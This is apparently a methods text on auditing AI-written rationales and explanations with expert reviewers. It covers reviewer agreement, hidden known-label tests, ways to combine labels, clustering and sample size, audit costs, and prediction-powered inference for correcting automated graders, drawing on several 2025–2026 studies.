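### Five clinicians rating whole explanations

Agreement can also vary a lot within one study. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked five clinicians to rate models' explanations of their predictions that a hospital patient would die or be readmitted. The models worked from structured records, such as laboratory results, or from discharge notes. The clinicians saw the patient's data, the explanation and the actual outcome, and gave each explanation three scores from 1 to 5. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance.

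| Prediction and data | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, structured records | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Readmission, structured records | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Death, discharge notes | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Readmission, discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Reviewers did not consistently agree most on any one criterion. The lowest kappa, 0.26, may partly reflect how similar the ratings were, with a mean of 4.14 and a standard deviation of 0.67. When most ratings are near the top of the scale, or when errors are rare, chance agreement is high, which can lower kappa. Standard Fleiss' kappa also treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5.

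The kappas are imprecise too. Each clinician rated 5 of the 25 cases in each row, for a total of 25 ratings per row, so at most 12 cases in a row can have had more than one rating. Some of the differences between rows may be due to chance. The clinicians rated whole explanations, and they might agree more or less often about single claims.

### Specialists tested on claims with known labels

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured specialists' accuracy directly by hiding claims with known labels among those they had to check. The claims came from long research reports that AI systems wrote after searching the web, not from chains of thought. The specialists were doctoral students who had published in the relevant field, such as public health or environmental engineering. Each wrote the research questions for the reports and chose the three reports they felt most confident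 checking. They knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Of the 143 test claims, the researchers made 120 by introducing an error into a real sentence from a report, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had verified against the cited source.

Working alone, the specialists labelled 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. Marking every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims contained inserted errors. At most 23 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were rejections of supported claims. They therefore missed at least 33 of the 120 inserted errors (28%), and may have missed as many as 56 (47%).

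The specialists then saw the verdicts and evidence of an AI checker that ran on GPT-4.1, and could revise their labels. They were told that both the checker and their own earlier labels contained mistakes. Accuracy rose to 80.4%. The counts here are calculated from the published percentages.

| Specialist's original label | AI checker's label | Claims | Specialist right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
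| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted 32 of the checker's 40 useful corrections and rejected 19 of its 23 harmful ones, so they did not simply defer to it. The bottom row shows that the specialists and the checker agreed on 80 claims, but both were wrong on 16 of them (20%). The specialists corrected none of these errors.

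In two further rounds with stronger checkers, accuracy rose to 85.3% and then 90.9%. No comparison group reviewed the same claims again without a checker, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the claims again. The 16 shared mistakes suggest that a second look alone helped little, though those claims may have been the hardest.

The 60.8% may not apply to a physician who checks a short rationale. A single claim in these reports could take hours to settle, and the researchers had designed the inserted errors to be realistic. The method would transfer easily, however. Auditors could add known claims to their own material and estimate *d*, the share of false claims that reviewers catch, and *f*, the share of true claims they wrongly flag. They could then correct the error rate that the reviewers report:

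true error rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The hypothetical reviewers above, who catch 80% of false claims and wrongly flag 4% of true ones, would report an error rate of 7.8% when the true rate is 5%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.05. Testing reviewers on claims already known to be true or false would also measure their skill directly, whereas Jin and colleagues could only suggest a link between physicians' skill and the number of flaws they found.

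Specialists also sometimes change their own labels. About a month after the first labeling, Huang and colleagues had their specialists relabel the ordinary claims while seeing all the checkers' verdicts and evidence, and 92.7% of the new labels matched the earlier ones.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

Auditors who collect several labels for a claim need a rule for combining them. The table applies four rules to 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, labeled by the same invented reviewers.

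| The audit counts a claim as false if | False claims caught (of 50) | True claims wrongly flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| a single reviewer flags it | 40 | 38 |
| any of three reviewers flags it | 50 | 110 |
| at least two of three flag it | 45 | 4 |
| all three flag it | 26 | 0 |

When false claims are rare, almost half of a single reviewer's flags are mistaken. A majority vote among three reviewers removes most of these mistaken flags, but this depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If all three learned the same outdated guideline, voting won't correct the error.

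Zhu and colleagues counted an error if any clinician marked it. They found factual errors in 17 of 60 explanations that wrongly predicted death or readmission, and in none of the 39 explanations for correct predictions. The difference is large, but the clinicians knew the outcomes, and errors were more likely to be counted in cases that more clinicians rated.

When two reviewers agree on a claim, a third vote can't change the verdict. A third reviewer who labels only the disputed claims, without seeing the earlier labels, therefore gives the same result as a majority vote of three reviewers on every claim. In the example, the third reviewer would label 89 claims instead of 1,000.

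Discussion lets a reviewer point out evidence that a colleague overlooked, but it can also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that a second reviewer with a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first. Reviewers should therefore record their own labels before they talk, and auditors should keep the labels from both before and after the discussion.

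Some disagreements should remain open, because a vote can label a claim "true" or "false" when the evidence supports neither. But reviewers can choose "uncertain" because they haven't searched long enough, so auditors should ask them what evidence is missing.

### Three models voting on physicians' corrections

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find errors in medical reasoning. The researchers had language models insert errors into rationales and label the altered steps. Then 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the original rationales and the error labels. The researchers used language models to decide which of the physicians' corrections to accept.

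One physician annotated each question and another usually checked the result. The checkers corrected 2,735 of 15,982 records (17.1%), and a final spot check of 504 records found no further errors. But when two physicians independently annotated 1,000 questions, they labeled 15.3% of the steps differently, so their average error rate was at least 7.6%. The checkers may have fixed many such errors later, but the spot check was probably less demanding than a fresh review, because it found none.

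Two physicians annotated the rationales independently, with a kappa of 0.69. This may overstate their agreement, since both saw the same proposed labels and could simply accept them. Errors were also common in the altered rationales. If the physicians marked errors about equally often, the published figures imply that each marked nearly half the steps as wrong. They would probably have had a lower kappa on ordinary rationales with few errors.

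The physicians also disputed reasoning that the researchers had taken to be correct. They found errors in the original rationale in 17.7% of records where an expert had written it and 5.3% of records where a model had. Rationales written by experts therefore need checking before anyone uses them as an answer key. The difference doesn't show that models reason better than experts, because the researchers had kept only model-written rationales that reached the right answer, and the two sets of rationales covered different questions.

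When a physician corrected a rationale or an error label, three models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than a third physician, judged whether the correction was justified. If fewer than two approved it, the researchers removed the question from the benchmark. They removed 1,600 of 14,981 questions (11%) this way.

Having models judge the corrections makes sense partly because one physician's correction may only reflect a preference for one acceptable test over another. The researchers told the models to reject such corrections. Paying a third physician to judge every correction would have cost far more. A mistaken rejection also does limited damage, because it removes the question instead of restoring a label the physician had called wrong.

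Zheng and colleagues also found that a model trained on the reviewed data detected 76.7% of wrong steps, compared with 70.1% for one trained on unreviewed data. This is some evidence that the review as a whole improved the data, although the test labels came from the same review process. It does not show that the vote improved on the physicians' work, because the researchers did not test the physicians' corrections without the vote.

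The main objection is that the three models may share mistakes, since they probably learned from many of the same texts. If each model wrongly rejects 20% of sound corrections and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote rejects about 10%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote rejects 20%, the same as a single model. Jiang and colleagues' automated graders had widely differing error rates, which shows that models do not always err together, but Zheng and colleagues do not measure how often these three did.

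A correct physician is most likely to lose the vote when the models get the point wrong. Removing the questions where this happens makes the benchmark easier for models in the areas where physicians know more than the models do. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 voted on corrections and then took the test. Of the nine leading models tested, GPT-5.4 scored highest and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest, so voting did not guarantee a good score. Nobody has tested the three models on the removed questions, so it is unknown whether voting raised their scores.

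Physicians could settle much of this by reviewing a random sample of the 1,600 removed questions without seeing the votes. If they sided with the original physician in most cases, that would mean the vote had discarded good corrections. Zheng and colleagues plan to release the original annotations and the votes, so other researchers could run this check.

### Radiologists who changed their verdict

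The radiology study shows how a model's argument can help experts see an error. A scan report listed four fractured ribs, and the patient also had a dislocated hip. Asked to summarise the report in simple words, GPT-4o mini wrote that "there are no serious fractures detected". Two radiologists scored this answer accurate and complete, a third scored it ambiguous or incomplete, and none marked it as a clinically significant error. After they read Gemini's reasons for rejecting it, all three gave it the lowest score.

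The later verdict is better supported, because anyone can compare the answer with the report. Shin and colleagues suggest that the answer's fluent, professional tone misled the radiologists, even though they were told to put safety and accuracy above fluency. Fatigue is another possible explanation, since each scored 1,200 answers.

On the 65 answers where the radiologists had disagreed, agreement (AC1) rose from 0.126 to 0.846 after they read Gemini's reasons and discussed the cases with a senior colleague. They overruled Gemini on only 6 of the 65. They had all read the same argument, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right. The panel was also a less independent check on Gemini, because Gemini's reasoning had helped shape the scores used to measure its 90.5% match.

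Researchers could include deliberately wrong arguments among an AI checker's arguments to test whether experts judge them or just follow them. Huang and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of what to expect: specialists gave in 4 of the 23 times that the AI checker contradicted a label they had got right.

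## Sample size and cost

The biologists who reviewed GPT-4's gene essays confirmed 354 of 403 sentences, or 88%. The 95% margin of error would be about 3 points if the sentences were independent, but they came from only 20 essays, and sentences in the same essay tend to be right or wrong together. A second false sentence in one essay is therefore weaker evidence of GPT-4's general accuracy than a false sentence in another essay would be.

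### How much another claim from the same rationale adds

Statisticians call such groups clusters. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the claims in a cluster are. It is 0 if claims from one rationale are no more alike than claims from different rationales, and 1 if all the claims in a rationale get the same verdict. With an average of *m* claims per rationale, the design effect is

*D* = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

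Dividing the number of claims by *D* gives the effective sample size, the number of independent claims that would carry as much information.

The 20 essays average about 20 sentences each. If ρ is 0.1, *D* is about 2.9, so the 403 sentences give about as much precision as 138 independent ones. The margin of error then grows from 3.2 to 5.4 points.

The assumed ρ of 0.1 is probably not too high. In the distillation study by Jiang and colleagues, steps were much more likely to be wrong when the answer was wrong. On the questions that both students got right or both got wrong, this difference alone implies a ρ of about 0.06 for the original student and 0.09 for the distilled one. Anything else the steps of a rationale share, such as a hard topic, would raise ρ further.

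Correlations can be much higher. Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for models' test scores with and without accounting for clustering in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error was 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without. With about 16 questions per passage, that implies a ρ of roughly 0.5. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two standard errors were close, and ρ was only about 0.1. These are correlations between answers, not between claims in a rationale. But if ρ were 0.5 in the gene essays, the 403 sentences would be only as informative as 38 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about 10 points.

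Auditors who have the labels don't need to guess ρ. They can give each rationale one score and treat the rationales as the sample, as Phillips and colleagues did with SynthPert. This gave Phillips and colleagues a sample of 17 rationales rather than all the sentences in them, which is why the interval around their gap was so wide. Auditors can also use a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and records how much the result varies. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) resampled whole questions and kept all the steps of each, so its intervals allow for clustering.

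Neither method makes results from a small number of rationales reliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for standard errors that correct for clustering. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time give one 8% to 12% of the time. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model with clustering built in gave reliable intervals at every sample size. An audit of 20 essays is small enough that the usual margin of error is too narrow.

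### More rationales or more claims from each

The table shows four ways to check 400 claims when ρ is 0.1 and 88% of claims are correct.

| Rationales | Claims checked in each | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 138 | 5.4 points |
| 40 | 10 | 211 | 4.4 points |
| 80 | 5 | 286 | 3.8 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 3.2 points |

Checking more claims in the same rationales helps less and less, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of rationales divided by ρ. For 20 rationales and a ρ of 0.1, that limit is 200.

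Each new rationale also takes time, because the reviewer has to read the question or the patient's case first. If this takes *a* minutes and each claim takes *b* minutes, the most efficient number of claims per rationale is

*m* = √[(*a*/*b*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If reading the case takes 12 minutes, checking each claim takes 6 minutes and ρ is 0.1, *m* is about 4. In 100 hours, a reviewer could check 4 claims in each of 167 rationales, for an effective sample of about 513 claims. Checking 15 claims in each of 59 rationales would take the same time but give an effective sample of about 367. When cases take longer to read, it makes sense to check more claims in each rationale.

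Reviewers should pick those claims at random rather than take the first few, since early steps often restate the question. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a model had to describe blood flow in the leg veins. Its first four steps were true and its last three were false.

Reviewers can estimate claim accuracy by checking a few claims per rationale. To estimate the share of error-free rationales, they have to check every claim, because a reviewer who has checked 4 of 15 claims can't know whether the other 11 are true. Auditors can estimate that share more precisely only by adding rationales.

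Several rationales for the same question also form a cluster, because they share that question's difficulty. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A second answer to every question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but even unlimited answers cut it by only two thirds. Adding new questions can keep reducing the variance beyond that limit. When auditors compare two models, they should use the same questions for both, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

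### Random, consecutive and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every rationale is equally likely to be chosen, so the sample's error rate is a fair estimate of the error rate in the whole set.

A consecutive sample takes rationales in the order they come, as Savage and colleagues did with GPT-4's first 100. This stops auditors from picking interesting cases, but the order may matter if the question bank is sorted by topic or the company updates its model halfway through.

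Jiang and colleagues used stratified sampling for their expert's check. This method lets auditors draw equal random samples of rationales for right and wrong answers, even if the model is usually right. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of scientific and logical problems for which people marked the first false step in each solution, mixed right and wrong final answers to balance sound and flawed reasoning.

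A comparison of rationales for right and wrong answers is more precise when the two groups are the same size. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and claim accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 between rationales in each group. A random sample of 100 rationales would include about 5 for wrong answers, and the difference in mean claim accuracy between the groups would have a standard error of 0.09. With 50 rationales in each group, the standard error would be 0.04.

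But a balanced sample gives the wrong overall error rate unless auditors reweight it. With the Stanford audit's shares of flawed rationales, 18% for right answers and 65% for wrong ones, an equal mix would give 41.5%. If 78% of answers are right, the correct overall rate is

0.78 × 18% + 0.22 × 65% ≈ 28%

Reweighting requires knowing each group's share of the full set, which is easy when a program grades the answers.

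Some audits deliberately choose claims that are likely to be false. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) split chatbot answers to medical questions into short sections and sent 834 of them to medical experts, mostly ones where the first reviewers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. The experts found errors in 703 (84%). If all the sections they did not see were correct, the error rate for all 2,161 sections containing claims would be about 33%. Cecil and Freedman warn that detection scores based on this selection are not unbiased estimates for all sections.

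Huang and colleagues also favoured important and risky claims when choosing 40 from each research report for their specialists. This makes sensible use of the specialists' limited time if the aim is to find serious errors. To estimate an overall error rate from such a sample, auditors would have to record each claim's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

### When reviewers check wrong answers more thoroughly

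Zhao and colleagues built PULSE to detect false reasoning steps from a model's internal activity, so that the model could look up medical facts only when it needed them. To train and test PULSE, they gave a GPT model the correct answer to each question and had it label 10,088 reasoning steps.

Two graduate students then checked the labels by breaking steps into single claims and looking for medical or biological references. They reviewed every rationale with a wrong answer and corrected the labels they found mistaken. Of the rationales with right answers, they reviewed only a random sample from 100 questions, about 400 steps, and found more than 95% of the labels accurate. The students divided the questions between them, so there is no measure of their agreement.

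People corrected the labels for wrong answers, while most of the labels for right answers came straight from the GPT model. This saved a lot of work and put the effort where errors were most likely, but comparing the two groups could then show a gap that doesn't exist.

Suppose 20% of steps are false in rationales for both right and wrong answers, and the automated grader misses a quarter of the false steps but never flags a true one, so its labels are 95% accurate. Reviewers then find the missed errors, but only in the rationales for wrong answers. The measured error rate is now 20% for wrong answers and 15% for right ones. Right answers seem to come with better reasoning only because nobody corrected their labels. If the grader instead flagged some true steps but missed no false ones, right answers would seem to come with worse reasoning.

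The difference in checking is not an error in Zhao and colleagues' results, because they did not use their labels to compare the reasoning behind right and wrong answers. It matters for anyone who reuses the labels to make that comparison, and perhaps for the detector, which may have learned some of the difference. Auditors can avoid the problem by reviewing a random sample from each group and keeping the grader's original labels. They can then estimate the grader's mistakes separately for right and wrong answers and correct each group's rate in the same way.

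### What an audit costs

The cost of the reviewers' time is

cost = rationales × claims per rationale × (minutes per claim / 60) × reviewers × hourly pay

These estimates assume 100 rationales with 15 claims each, 6 minutes of review per claim, and a rate of $100 an hour. One reviewer would need 150 hours and cost $15,000, and two would cost $30,000. Having a third reviewer label every claim would bring the total to $45,000. If the third reviewer labels only the claims the first two disagree on, and they disagree on 9%, the total would be about $31,350.

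Few studies report how long experts take to check a claim. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Three professional annotators each checked 1,952 claims from models' answers to questions about misinformation in Japan. This took 294 hours in total, or 3 minutes per claim for each annotator, and cost $14,632, or about $7.50 per claim for all three opinions. The annotators were not scientists, and they worked from up to ten web pages that a program had found for each claim.

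Medical experts took much longer in *Decide less, communicate more*, by Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025). Five experts, paid $22 to $35 an hour, spent about 20 minutes on each health claim from Reddit. They too received the evidence in advance, as summaries of ten clinical trials, but they had to rate each trial's relevance and write a paragraph explaining their verdict. The study cost $1,432 for 100 verdicts. Agreement was low despite the extra time. In the last round, all five experts judged the same five claims, and kappa for the overall verdict was 0.12. In 20 of those 25 judgements, the expert found none of the trials relevant.

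Neither figure includes searching for evidence from scratch. Hu and colleagues allowed about ten minutes for such a search before marking a sentence unverified. Huang and colleagues' specialists spent more than 400 hours in total, at about $30 an hour, and a single hard claim could take hours.

Pay varies even more than time. Cecil and Freedman paid medical experts $130 an hour. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of models' advice on how urgently patients need care, paid US physicians $200 an hour and others $125. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), oncologists worked out the recommended treatment from patients' notes at $500 an hour. Each note took 46.5 minutes and cost about $390. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 to compare two answers. Each comparison took about 30 minutes, so the physicians earned about $8 an hour. Narayanan and colleagues paid $10 per ether0 rationale but did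 not report the time.

The next table applies some of these figures to the same 1,500 claims.

| Minutes per claim | Hourly pay | Hours for one reviewer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $50 | 75 | $3,750 |
| 6 | $100 | 150 | $15,000 |
| 20 | $30 | 500 | $15,000 |
| 20 | $200 | 500 | $100,000 |

The first row is close to what Niwa and colleagues paid, and the last row combines the medical experts' 20 minutes with a US physician's pay. Specialists' time may be a bigger obstacle than money, since 500 hours is about three months of full-time work for one specialist. Auditors should therefore run a pilot to time how long experts take to check a few rationales before choosing a sample size.

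### Correcting an automated grader with a small expert sample

An automated grader can label thousands of steps cheaply, but the error rate estimated from its labels may be far off. Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of steps labeled by experts to measure and correct for this discrepancy.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the method for yes-or-no labels. The grader labels *N* steps, with *f* = 1 for a step it marks wrong and *f* = 0 otherwise. Both the grader and an expert label a separate random sample of *n* steps, and *y* is the expert's label. The corrected error rate is

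θ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)

The first sum runs over the *N* steps that only the grader labelled, and the second over the expert's sample. The second term is the grader's average mistake, counting a false alarm as +1 and a miss as −1.

Suppose the grader marks 30% of 10,000 steps as wrong. In a random sample of 200 other steps, the expert finds 20 false alarms (10% of the sample) and 4 misses (2%). The corrected error rate is therefore 30% − 10% + 2% = 22%.

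Without the correction, the 30% estimate would be off by 8 points, even though the large sample would give it a margin of error of only 0.9 points.

The grader also helps correct for an unrepresentative expert sample. Suppose the grader had marked 33% of the 200 steps wrong, compared with 30% of the 10,000. The sample would then probably contain slightly more false steps than usual. With the same 20 false alarms and 4 misses, the expert would find 25% of the 200 steps false, but the corrected rate would still be 22%.

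PPI++ can make the correction more precise by giving the grader's labels less weight when they are less informative. Its estimate is the expert's rate plus λ times the grader's rate in the large sample minus its rate in the small one, with the subtraction done before multiplying by λ. The value of λ is chosen to minimize the variance, and in the example it is about 0.63.

| Method | Margin of error | Expert labels that would be as precise alone |
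|---|---|---|
| 200 expert labels alone | 5.7 points | 200 |
| Correction from catch and false-alarm rates | 5.9 points | 191 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.8 points | 291 |
| PPI++ | 4.1 points | 391 |

The plain version saves about 30% of the expert labels (200 instead of 291), and PPI++ saves about half. At 6 minutes per step and $100 an hour, each label costs $10, so the savings are about $900 and $1,900. An audit that needed a narrower margin would save more money.

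The second row uses the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the formula given earlier for correcting reviewers' error rates. It also gives 22%, but here it is slightly less precise than an estimate that ignores the grader. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than this estimator in large samples.

### When the correction fails

The steps that experts check must be a random sample of the kind the grader labelled. If experts check only rationales with wrong answers, or only steps on which two graders disagree, they measure the grader's mistakes on unusual steps, and the correction may make the overall error rate less accurate. The same problem arises when auditors measure the grader's mistakes on one model and apply the correction to another. Jiang and colleagues' grader overstated some models' error rates more than others', so a single correction would have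 distorted the comparison between models. Auditors need a separate expert sample for each model, and separate samples for right and wrong answers if they want to compare those.

A poor grader saves few expert labels, if any. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the squared correlation between the grader's and the experts' labels should be at least 0.4, and that a grader below 0.2 is too poor to use. The squared correlation is 0.50 in the example above. It is only about 0.10 for Gemini in the radiology study by Shin and colleagues, where most of Gemini's flags were false alarms. With those flags, plain prediction-powered inference would have given an estimate with more than three times the variance of one based on the panel's labels alone. PPI++ would have avoided this by giving Gemini's flags little weight, but would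 have saved at most a tenth of the labels. This problem is likely whenever errors are rare.

The correction is still needed when agreement is high. Arawjo found in simulations that statistical tests on a grader's raw scores produce too many false findings, and that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". His software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels, and measuring rare mistakes takes many more. The 2% miss rate in the example comes from four steps in a sample of 200, and a different sample of that size could easily have contained one or eight.

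Clustering also affects the correction. The margins in the table assume that the 200 steps are independent, but steps from only 20 rationales are not. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the standard method on television news, using software that identified politicians on screen. The method's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. Their version, which accounts for clusters, can reach the intended 95%. It also works when experts have checked only some of the steps in a rationale, as long as the choice of steps does not depend on their content. Like the design effect, it favours spreading the expert's 200 steps over many rationales.

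The method also relies on the expert's labels being correct. If experts miss a quarter of the false steps, the corrected rate will be about a quarter too low, no matter how many steps the grader has labelled. In Huang and colleagues' study, the specialists at best missed a quarter of the inserted errors.
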